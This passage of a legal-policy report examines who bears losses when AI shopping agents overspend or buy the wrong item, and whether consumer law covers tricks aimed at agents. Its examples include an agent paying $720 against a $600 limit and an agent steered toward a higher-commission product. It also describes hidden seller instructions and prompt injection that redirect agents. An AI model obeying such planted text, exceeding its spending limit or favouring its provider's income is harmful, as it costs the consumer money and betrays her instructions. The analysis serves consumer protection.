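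Busch would start with guidance on how existing law applies to agents and turn design rules into protocol rules once it is clearer which standards will last. That could take a long time. PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). McConvey reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) that the two card networks and Ant International, a payment company, are working to make their protocols compatible. Rules about what any protocol must record could be set without waiting for one to win. They would still not cover agents such as Comet when they shop through ordinary websites, where a purchase may involve none of these protocols.

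## Who pays when the agent overspends or buys the wrong thing?

If the agent pays $720 despite a $600 limit, the consumer's quickest remedy is to ask her bank or card issuer for a refund. The rules for that refund are separate from the rules that decide whether she has a contract with the shop. A refund therefore doesn't cancel any debt she owes the shop, which could in theory still sue her for the price. Few shops would sue over one dishwasher, though, so whoever loses the payment dispute will usually bear the loss.

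If she saw the $720 price on a screen and approved it, she authorised the payment under every set of rules below. If the agent went over the limit by itself, liability depends on how she paid.

### US debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card payments and most electronic transfers from a US consumer's bank account. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

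The regulation limits what a consumer can lose to a thief. She owes at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of learning that her card or code is missing, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She must also report any unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. If she misses that deadline, she is liable without limit for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

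Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a Federal Reserve guide, gives an example. A thief takes a debit card on Monday, and its owner notices the same day but waits until Friday to report it. The thief spends $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday. The owner owes $50 for Tuesday and all $100 for Thursday, because a report by Wednesday would have stopped Thursday's payment.

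The $50 and $500 limits apply only when a card or code is lost or stolen, which isn't the case when an agent overspends. If the $720 payment counted as unauthorised and the consumer reported it within the 60 days, she would therefore owe nothing. The bank couldn't make her pay because she had been careless or because her account agreement said so. If the payment counted as authorised, she would bear the full $720.

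She will probably lose on that point, because the definition has an exception for anyone she gave her card, code or other means of access. Their transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank they no longer have permission. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, reports that the official interpretation applies this exception even when that person exceeds her limits. If she lends her brother her debit card to buy a $600 dishwasher and he buys one for $720, she can't recover the extra $120 from her bank.

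Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, an online collection of laws. Unlike the brother, then, an AI agent can't itself be a person. This doesn't help the consumer much, because the payment is authorised either way. If the agent is only her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If its actions are the agent provider's, she gave that organisation access to her account.

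Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm analysis, considers the question largely settled. It says a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting transactions unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank has broken its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, however, treats it as an open question whether connecting an agent to an account counts as handing over an "access device", Regulation E's term for a card, code or other means of access. According to Chargeflow, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation E, had issued no rule or guidance on AI agents by November 2026.

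A payment token might give the consumer a better argument. If her agent never had her card, only a token that was supposed to work up to $600, she could say that she never gave it the means to spend $720. The bank would reply that she received a dishwasher, which looks like a benefit. Returning the machine promptly would weaken that reply but may not defeat it.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct errors, which include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones, according to Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm writing for banks. The dishwasher payment probably doesn't count as an incorrect transfer. If the agent ordered a payment of $720 and the bank sent $720, the bank made no mistake. It would have made one if it had sent $720 when the agent ordered $600.

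The consumer has a stronger claim if an attacker took control of the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the exception doesn't apply to someone who obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent send $720 to a stranger. The stranger had no permission to take the money, and the consumer received nothing for it. The bank could still argue that the agent made the payment and that the consumer had willingly given the agent access.

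The exception ends only when the consumer notifies her bank, so if she stops trusting her agent, she should tell the bank as well as delete the app. Otherwise she could remain liable for anything the agent buys afterward.

### US credit cards

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. But the issuer can do so by showing actual, implied or *apparent* authority, so a spending limit that the consumer set privately for her agent may not protect her.

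Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. The Consumer Bankers Association calls this unclear at best. Much could depend on who knew about the limit. If she stored her card with the agent and told nobody else about the $600, the agent would have appeared to have authority to spend $720. If she had signed a mandate with a $600 maximum and the issuer received it before approving the payment, the issuer could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to spend more.

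As under Regulation E, a consumer can lose her claim if she benefited. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. He couldn't claim unauthorised use, even though a different person may have made the charges, because he had benefited from the arrangement. A consumer who keeps a $720 dishwasher her agent bought has benefited by more than that, so her claim could fail for the same reason.

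Under Regulation Z, she can also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to buy them. She has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. If she notices the charge before the dishwasher arrives, she can refuse delivery and tell the issuer that she never accepted the machine. The shop will answer that it delivered what her agent ordered. She would then need to show that the order didn't bind her, which is again a question of contract and agency law.

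Even so, a credit card gives her more grounds to dispute the charge than a debit card does. Goodwin expects some buyers to use this to present regret as a failure of acceptance or delivery, leaving the merchant to bear the loss in practice.

### Consent to a payment in the UK and EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which implemented it, a payment is unauthorised if the payer didn't consent to it in the way she and her payment provider had agreed. Chargeflow notes that someone else can start a payment for her, so using an agent doesn't in itself make a payment unauthorised.

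Neither law has Regulation E's exception for consumers who give someone else their card or code. The dispute is about what the consumer consented to. If she and her bank agreed that the agent could spend up to $600, she did not consent to a payment of $720. If her agreement with the bank treats every payment made with a particular token as hers, the bank will argue that she consented to the whole $720 and that the limit was a matter between her and the agent.

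Strong customer authentication should prevent many of these disputes. For most online payments, the bank must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The bank must also tie the check to the exact amount and the payee, so a consumer who completes it for a $720 payment will struggle to deny that she agreed to that amount.

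An agent working alone tends to fail this check. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that the bank's software detects a connection from a data centre, with no typing or screen touches, and requires further proof that a human is there. The agent has no fingerprint and can't receive a code by text message, so the payment fails. Once a customer has authenticated a payment to a shop, the shop can sometimes charge her again later, as with a subscription, but this doesn't work well when the agent chooses a shop she has never used. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that more than 30 European card issuers, including Barclays and ING, already support agent purchases that meet the requirement through passkeys.

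If the payment was unauthorised, the payment provider must refund it by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it suspects the consumer of fraud. The consumer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The provider must prove that she consented, and a record showing that someone used her card or token isn't necessarily enough. If her card was lost, stolen or misappropriated, she may have to pay up to £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU.

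She loses this protection if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting her security details. PSD2 describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN in plain view beside the card. Typing her online banking password into an unknown browser agent might be that careless, but connecting a well-known agent through a token from her own bank is not. A provider that didn't require strong authentication can generally hold her liable only for fraud, even if she was grossly negligent, so a bank that lets agents skip the check takes on much of the risk.

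A payer can also reclaim a payment she did authorise if it was initiated by or through the seller, her authorisation didn't specify the exact amount, and the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask. Card payments are usually initiated through the seller, and an advance instruction to buy "a dishwasher for up to $600" doesn't specify an exact amount. But if the agent's click on a $720 checkout counts as her authorisation, the amount was exact and the rule doesn't help her.

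In July 2026, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledged that UK payment regulations predate AI agents and asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government has also committed to start revoking the strong authentication rules so that the Financial Conduct Authority can replace them with less prescriptive ones. A review had found that the existing rules reduced fraud but made paying more cumbersome. If the new rules no longer tie each approval to an exact amount, agents will be able to pay more easily without the consumer's involvement, and there will be more disputes about what the consumer agreed to.

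The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow had found no response from the Treasury by 16 November. Buckingham Capital Consulting notes that the 2017 regulations remain in force until Parliament or ministers replace them. HM Treasury reports that the EU has reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Directive and a Payment Services Regulation. The law firm Simmons & Simmons says in *Payments View* (2026) that the UK's proposals take quite a different approach from the EU's.

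### What the card networks add

The card networks' "zero liability" rules protect consumers more than US law requires, generally sparing cardholders even the $50 they could otherwise owe for unauthorised transactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the card issuer first reimburses the cardholder, then uses a chargeback to recover the money from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. The merchant can stop the chargeback by producing enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

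That evidence is harder to provide when an agent placed the order, which is one reason to use signed mandates. A mandate for up to $600 is good evidence for a shop that charged $580, but not for one that charged $720. Goodwin also warns that a merchant with a high chargeback rate can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards.

Visa's rules now cover agents explicitly. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the new framework to 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the edition of 24 October makes the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company that lets agents pay with Visa cards. The same rules require the provider to verify the cardholder's identity, get her consent, put an expiry date on her instructions and use only the criteria she set. It must also keep the order confirmation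 available for at least 120 days.

As written, the responsibility rule makes the consumer responsible for the $120. But Visa says its rulebook governs how its financial institution clients take part in its system, and the consumer isn't one of them. The rule would probably bind her only through terms she accepted from her card issuer or agent provider. In the US, an issuer couldn't use those terms to make her pay more for an unauthorised debit than Regulation E allows. The rule may matter more in disputes between the companies. If the law required an issuer to refund the consumer, a merchant could cite the rule to resist the chargeback, leaving the issuer with the loss.

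An agent that pays $720 has also departed from the cardholder's criteria, so its provider may have broken Visa's rules. Visa can disqualify the provider, but that doesn't compensate the consumer. Chargeflow found no separate procedure for agent disputes in the rules, and FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, considers it largely unresolved how the merchant, issuer and agent platform divide losses when a dispute goes beyond simple fraud.

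American Express promised more on 14 April 2026, when it announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that depart from an intent the cardholder authenticated. A $720 purchase under a $600 limit is a clear example. American Express would refund the full amount and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error.

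The protection applies only if the card is a US credit card issued by American Express, the agent is registered, and the agent has sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated instructions. The cardholder must first try to return the item if a return is possible. American Express may also reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. "Quiet" might fail for the same reason, while "no louder than 44 decibels" should pass. The published terms describe the protection as a future one, and the technical specification for registering agents was still under development at the time of the announcement.

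A consumer can lose all of these protections if the agent pays another way. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. x402 has no chargebacks, and FBT Gibbons concludes that Regulation E's protection wouldn't apply either. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for the lowest price will choose such systems because they may cost merchants less than cards. A consumer could then save a few dollars but lose her right to dispute the purchase, without having chosen to.

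### Who bears the $120 excess?

The table applies if the agent exceeded the limit without the consumer's approval, no attacker was involved, and she hasn't returned the machine.

| How the agent paid | Who probably bears the $120 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | The consumer | She had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission, or the token shouldn't have worked above $600 |
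| US credit card | The consumer, if the agent had apparent authority | The issuer knew the limit, in which case the issuer or the shop may pay |
| UK or EU card or bank payment | The payment provider, if her consent stopped at $600 | Her agreement with the provider treats all of the agent's payments as hers, or she was grossly negligent |
| American Express protection, once available | American Express | The agent wasn't registered, or didn't send her instructions |
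| Stablecoin without a dispute system | The consumer | The shop or agent provider agrees to refund her |

If a consumer authorises an agent to spend up to $600 on a dishwasher and it spends $720, payment law rarely treats only the extra $120 as unauthorised. A successful claim normally reverses the whole payment, and the shop will then want the dishwasher back. A consumer who wants to keep the dishwasher but objects to the price would have to negotiate a partial refund or ask the agent provider for the difference.

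### The wrong purchase at an acceptable price

An agent can stay within the budget and still buy the wrong thing. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a replacement filter that doesn't fit and costs twice as much as the right one. Goodwin describes a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that she obviously wanted a ticket she could use, but the bank would see a payment to an airline, at a permitted price, made by an agent she had chosen.

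Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026) predicts many disputes in which the consumer calls the charge unauthorised while the bank and the merchant consider it valid. The bank and the merchant will usually be right that the payment itself was valid. A bank can easily check a numerical limit, but it cannot tell from a $580 charge whether the dishwasher is quiet enough.

Whether the consumer can dispute the charge for the dishwasher depends on who made the mistake. If the shop correctly listed the machine at 52 decibels and the agent misjudged that as quiet, the shop delivered what it promised, and she has no good grounds for a chargeback. If the shop listed the same machine at 40 decibels, she can dispute the charge because the goods don't match their description. In the UK, a credit card issuer shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation and breach of contract on most items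 costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, so she could claim the money directly from the issuer.

Consumers in the EU and UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without having to show who was at fault. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, while the consumer normally pays to send the item back. This right applies equally to the $720 machine and the noisy $580 one, even if she can't prove what she told her agent, which makes it more useful than payment law for many ordinary mistakes.

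The right to withdraw has limits, though. Returning a dishwasher is expensive, and she may have to pay for any loss in value if she used it more than was needed to test it. She can't keep the machine and claim only the $120. The right doesn't cover made-to-order goods or hotel bookings for specific dates. It also doesn't cover airline tickets, so it wouldn't help Goodwin's traveller. The 14 days could also pass unnoticed if the agent handles the order messages and she doesn't install the machine straight away. If the shop doesn't tell her about the right, she gets up to 12 more months to withdraw, but it's uncertain whether telling her agent is enough.

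US buyers, who lack this general right, may never have seen the shop's return policy if an agent did the buying. Goodwin asks whether an agent provider should treat a purchase as authorised once it meets the most important conditions, such as whether the item is refundable, or should make the user review and accept the shop's terms before every purchase. Requiring this review would prevent more disputes but make the agent less attractive. A consumer could avoid much of the problem by telling her agent to buy only from shops that accept returns.

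### What US banks and regulators want

The Consumer Bankers Association, which held a two-day symposium on agent payments in autumn 2025, predicts that many consumers will ask their banks for compensation when an agent makes a mistake, whatever the law says. But it considers immediate changes to the law unlikely and possibly unnecessary, and suggests private rules that would bind AI developers and merchants as well as banks. Elsewhere, it argues that clear liability rules in 1978 gave people the confidence to use electronic payments, and that AI now needs similar clarity.

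The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has also asked regulators and Congress to consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorised to make. Its representative Paige Pidano Paridon made the request in testimony published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster. Banks can also act on their own, and Goodwin notes that they may restrict or forbid the use of their cards and accounts by agents.

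Regulators have mostly described the problem. Chargeflow reports that in a September 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to agent shopping and listed liability among the unsolved issues. Later that month, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

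According to Chargeflow, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB in March 2026 to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. This would move some losses from consumers to banks, which would object to paying for purchases that exceeded limits they had never seen. That objection is reasonable when the $600 limit exists only in a conversation between the consumer and her agent, but much weaker when the bank has received a signed limit and could have declined the payment automatically.

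## Do the rules on deception and dark patterns cover tricks aimed at an agent?

A card dispute may get one buyer her money back for a noisy dishwasher, but it won't stop the seller from misleading the next buyer's agent. Consumer law is meant to do that, but its main tests assume a human shopper, so a seller whose trick only software can read may argue that they don't apply. That argument is weak when the seller lies about noise, but stronger when the seller makes a true statement that happens to strongly influence AI models.

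### What a regulator has to prove

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers, meaning natural persons acting outside their trade or profession. To show that a trader misled them, a regulator normally has to prove two things:

- The trader gave false information, or presented true information in a way likely to deceive the average consumer.
- This was likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision that she would not have taken otherwise.

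The average consumer is an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's judgment. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the standard is the average member of that group. A transactional decision is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right. The Court has also treated closely related choices, such as the decision to enter a shop, as transactional decisions.

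A broader clause covers practices that fall short of professional diligence (the skill and care consumers can expect from an honest trader) and materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. A practice materially distorts her behaviour only if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to decide differently. The Directive also blacklists practices that are always unfair, whether or not they would influence the average consumer. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also relies on the concepts of the average consumer and the transactional decision, and has a blacklist.

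Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates their users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs users' ability to make free and informed decisions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the Directive or EU data protection law already covers. A shop that sells only its own stock is not a platform, unlike a marketplace for other sellers.

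In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Under a separate test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Consumers can't sue under this law themselves, but many state laws let them bring similar claims.

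### The argument that nobody was deceived

Suppose a seller hides a line in its product page telling AI assistants that its dishwasher is the quietest on sale. No human visitor can see it. The consumer's agent reads the line and buys the $580 machine without asking her, and the machine is loud. The seller could defend itself like this:

1. Only people are consumers, and an AI agent is not a person.
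2. A practice is unlawful only if it is likely to mislead a consumer, or to impair her ability to decide, and so change what she does.
3. The consumer never saw the hidden line, and a message can't mislead someone it never reaches. An average consumer looking at the same page would see an ordinary listing.
4. The agent chose the machine. The consumer made her last decision when she asked for a quiet dishwasher for up to $600, before the seller had any influence.
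5. The hidden line therefore changed no consumer's decision, and the seller broke no rule.

Busch asks whether the Directive and Article 25 will still serve their purpose when consumers delegate their purchases. He lists the lack of any provision protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. CMS calls the application of UK consumer law to shopping agents "uncertain and untested."

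### Why deceiving the agent can deceive its user

The defence is weak if the consumer approved the purchase. When an agent repeats a seller's claim that a machine is the quietest available and the user taps "approve," the claim has reached her through the agent. ChatGPT Wallet requires approval for every purchase, so the defence would matter mainly for agents that buy without approval.

Even then, the claim that only the agent made a decision is doubtful. Under the statutes on electronic contracts, the agent's order is generally the consumer's own order, so the seller can hold her to it. A seller that relies on this rule to demand payment can hardly argue that the decision was the software's when she complains of a lie. The definition of a transactional decision also doesn't require her to choose unaided. If she had sent her brother to the shop and the salesperson had lied to him, few courts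 would accept that she hadn't been deceived.

The average-person test is a harder problem, because an average person would not respond to text she can't see. But a seller that writes text only for agents has aimed it at people who shop through agents, so under the rule on groups a regulator can ask how it would affect the average member of that group. The FTC's policy statement has a similar rule for practices aimed at a particular group.

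A court would then have to decide which agent a reasonable shopper uses. Some models in Microsoft's simulated market followed planted instructions that others resisted. The seller could argue that a reasonable shopper would use an agent that ignores such tricks. A regulator could answer by testing the most widely used agents, since it only has to show that the practice is likely to mislead.

In the US, the FTC could avoid the question by relying on unfairness, which doesn't require anyone to have believed anything. A small loss can count as substantial injury if it affects many people, and a consumer can't easily avoid text that she can't see. The seller might reply that she could have avoided the loss by approving purchases herself, but that reply is weak if the approval screen would have shown only a product name and price.

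Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. A dishonest seller that lies to a buying agent for gain could therefore commit fraud even if no human ever reads the lie. Consumer law has no equally clear wording, and proving the dishonesty that fraud requires would be difficult if a selling agent invented the false claim by itself.

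### A false noise figure and an attractive badge

Suppose the selling agent says a dishwasher runs at 40 decibels when it runs at 52. The figure is false, concerns a main characteristic of the product, and would matter to anyone who wanted a quiet machine. A regulator doesn't need to explain how AI models behave, because the false figure would also change an average consumer's choice. US law presumes that express claims are material. The seller's only defence is that the consumer didn't read the figure herself, and a good answer is that her agent's order is attributed to her.

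If the same figure appears on the public product page, the defence hardly matters, since the seller is misleading human visitors too. The case is harder when the figure appears only in a conversation between two agents. The law probably still protects the buyer, but she or a regulator must obtain the logs to prove what the selling agent told her agent.

In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, an "Overall Pick" label made agents much more likely to choose a product. If a seller invents such a badge, the case is easy because the EU and UK blacklists include displaying a quality mark without the necessary authorisation. A regulator may therefore not need to show that the badge influenced anyone.

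If the marketplace actually awarded the badge, it is true, and the buyer gets a machine that meets her stated requirements. The badge changed what she bought, as a good advertisement can, but to find it unlawful a regulator would have to show that it deceived her or impaired her ability to make an informed decision. A badge that accurately reports other customers' purchases probably does neither, even if the model gives it far more weight than she would.

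The result could change if the badge implies something untrue. Under the Directive, accurate information can mislead through its overall presentation. If "Overall Pick" suggests an independent test but the marketplace awards it to products with the highest profit margins, a person and an agent would both draw the wrong conclusion. That false impression would make the badge unlawful, and the agent's stronger reaction would only increase the harm.

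### Would Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act cover agents?

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the Directive and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. Article 10(1) would add a general ban on designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, including a shop that sells only its own dishwashers.

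A new part of the blacklist would ban specific dark patterns in all circumstances. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the full list has 62 entries, including ten dark patterns such as creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. She thinks the list's advantage is that it sets clear boundaries, because having to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments has not stopped these practices.

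That advantage could be greater for agents, because a regulator could rely on the list without showing how an average consumer would have reacted. But the list only partly matches agents' weaknesses. Because obstruction usually works on agents and shaming rarely does, a ban on making refusal complicated would help them more than a ban on shaming.

It is less clear whether the general ban covers tricks on agents. The word "consumers" allows the same defence as before. The proposal also defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, including contracts, without human intervention, so a seller could argue that the drafters knew how to mention agents and chose not to in Article 10. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, by Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether the proposal can provide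 a high level of protection where AI agents are involved.

Article 10 is better read as covering such tricks when they change what the consumer ends up buying. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) make clear that using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights, even when the agent has full autonomy. If sellers could freely manipulate agents, the agents' users would lose one of those rights in practice. The ban's reference to "economic behaviour" also supports this reading, since a purchase is economic behaviour whether the consumer or the agent makes it. However, the current Directive defines distortion by the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, which weakens this reading. If that definition carries over, there will still be a dispute about whether the consumer or the agent made the decision.

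Parliament and the member states' governments could settle the matter by adding a few words to Article 10, such as "or automated systems acting for them." In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch welcomes the proposal's rules on shopping agents in Article 26 as especially important for keeping consumers in control. Those rules bind the company that supplies the buying agent, so they don't replace a duty on the seller not to trick the agent.

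Under the proposal, a breach of Article 10 would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases. The Commission could also add new dark patterns to the blacklist without another full law, which could be useful as models change. The proposal doesn't protect consumers yet, because its rules would apply only 12 months after the final law enters into force. *Digitalregeln* gives 2030 as the latest date for them to become fully binding.

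### Rules written for screens

Much of EU consumer law governs how traders design what a person sees. It requires order buttons, withdrawal buttons and prominent information. Article 31 of the Digital Services Act also requires marketplaces to design their interfaces so that sellers can provide legally required information.

An agent that exchanges data directly with a shop encounters none of these designs. It requests a product's details and receives a list of fields, such as name, price and noise level. The list has no button, font size or top of the page, so Busch concludes that complying with such rules becomes structurally impossible. A shop's website could satisfy every rule while its data connection leaves out the withdrawal terms.

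These rules require prominent text so that the buyer notices an important fact before she decides, and that purpose still makes sense when an agent does the buying. The equivalent for an agent would be a rule about which facts the shop must send and when. Requiring the shop to send the full price of the requested version in its first reply would address the delayed costs that misled agents in Li and colleagues' experiments, whereas larger type would not.

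Busch also suggests that the law could require more information when the reader is software. An agent can process long disclosures that people ignore and pick out what matters to its user. Article 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would instead ease information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated. This makes sense for repetitive notices but would be a mistake for facts such as the noise level, because an agent that doesn't receive them has to guess or rely on the selling agent's sales talk.

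### The seller answers for its own agent

A seller can't avoid these rules by blaming its software. The best-known case on this point is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a traveller could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, and said so on another page of its website.

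Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information on which Moffatt reasonably relied. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

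The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Hungarian cable company that had given a customer one wrong date. It held that a single unintended error to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if he could have found the correct information himself. That ruling weakens a similar argument a seller might make, that the tribunal's reasoning doesn't help a customer with a buying agent because software can compare a chat with a product page in seconds.

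Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chat. A consumer whose agent dealt with the airline's agent might have no such record. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning on responsibility is hard to dispute, because a business chooses to use a selling agent, profits from its sales and can test what the agent tells customers.

The UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, takes the same position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should train the agent to respect customers' rights, test it before use, have people check its answers regularly, and correct problems quickly. The guidance requires accurate answers to questions about products and prices, and a false decibel figure would clearly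 not meet that requirement.

The guidance is about customers and doesn't mention a selling agent that talks only to a buying agent. But it covers people who "get information produced by" an AI agent as well as those who interact with one. A consumer who receives the noise figure through her own agent seems to fit that description. The law firm Cripps notes in *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* that the guidance is not law, though it shows how the CMA is likely to act. Cripps expects the CMA to reject an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as a mitigating factor.

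The CMA can decide, without going to court, that a business has broken the law, and HSF Kramer confirms that this power covers the conduct of AI agents. The CMA can fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

These rules solve a problem that contract law leaves open. In *Quoine*, the outcome depended on what the seller's programmer had known and intended. Under the EU rules and the FTC's deception test, a regulator doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. That matters because selling agents in the *Toolflation* experiment exaggerated without being told to.

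The buyer may not need the law on deception. In the EU and UK, goods must match the seller's description, and in the US, a factual promise about the goods can create a warranty. If a seller says a dishwasher runs at 40 decibels and it runs at 52, the seller has broken that promise, regardless of how an average consumer would have reacted to it. The buyer can ask the seller for a remedy, such as a refund, if she can prove the seller made the promise.

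### Where lawful optimisation ends

Shops have long written web pages to rank well in search engines, and some of what they do for AI agents is equally harmless. A shop that publishes accurate noise, size and energy figures for its dishwashers in a format agents can read sells more of them because they are easier to compare. The table shows how existing law probably treats this and other practices.

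| What the seller or marketplace does | Is it lawful? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives agents complete and accurate product data | Yes | The data helps agents follow their users' instructions |
| Picks the true wording that a model likes best | Probably | The buyer receives no false information |
| Sells a higher position in search results | Yes, if it discloses the payment | Hiding the payment is on the EU and UK blacklists |
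| Gives agents a lower noise figure than it shows people | No, if the lower figure is false | It is a lie about a main characteristic |
| Hides an instruction to choose its product | Probably not | It bypasses any comparison of the products |

The second row is the most open to dispute. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o would pay more for a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers than for one described as returned by one in ten. Using the first wording to sell to people is ordinary marketing, so it seems odd to call it unlawful because software read it.

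A shop can, however, test thousands of versions on a model cheaply, and any weakness it finds may affect everyone who uses that model. The consumer can't learn from experience, because she never sees the sentence that swayed her agent. If a seller knowingly exploited a severe flaw, a regulator could use the EU's general clause against it, arguing that an honest trader would not do so. The regulator would still have to prove that the practice appreciably impaired consumers' ability to make an informed decision. That is much easier when agents ignored a clearly better dishwasher than when they picked one of two equally good ones.

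The CMA recommends testing AI agents, including by comparing different versions, but a seller that measures only sales could select the version that exaggerates most. It would also need to check the chosen text for accuracy. The seller could also ask whether it would be willing to show the shopper exactly what it showed her agent. It would readily show her an accurate table of decibels or a sentence about satisfied buyers, but not a hidden instruction to ignore competing machines.

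## What must the agent's provider do for the consumer?

A buying agent can cost its user money even when every seller is honest, because its provider may earn more from one purchase than from another. Suppose a user asks for a quiet dishwasher under $600 and two models qualify. Buying either one would follow the user's instructions, but the provider could make the agent prefer the one that earns the provider more, and the user would see an ordinary receipt.

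In a March 2026 research paper, the CMA calls this the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant." People could end up with products that earn someone else more but suit them less, possibly at higher prices. It adds that personalisation makes steering harder to see. Two neighbours who ask for a dishwasher may get different recommendations for good reasons, so they can't learn much by comparing them. The CMA also expects people who delegate for a long time to become worse at checking what their agents do.

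### How the provider's income can affect the choice

Suppose machine A costs $540 and its seller pays the agent provider a 2% commission, or $10.80. Machine B is equally good but costs $590, and its seller pays 8%, or $47.20. A loyal agent buys A, but an agent that maximises its provider's income buys B, which earns the provider $36.40 more and costs the user $50 more.

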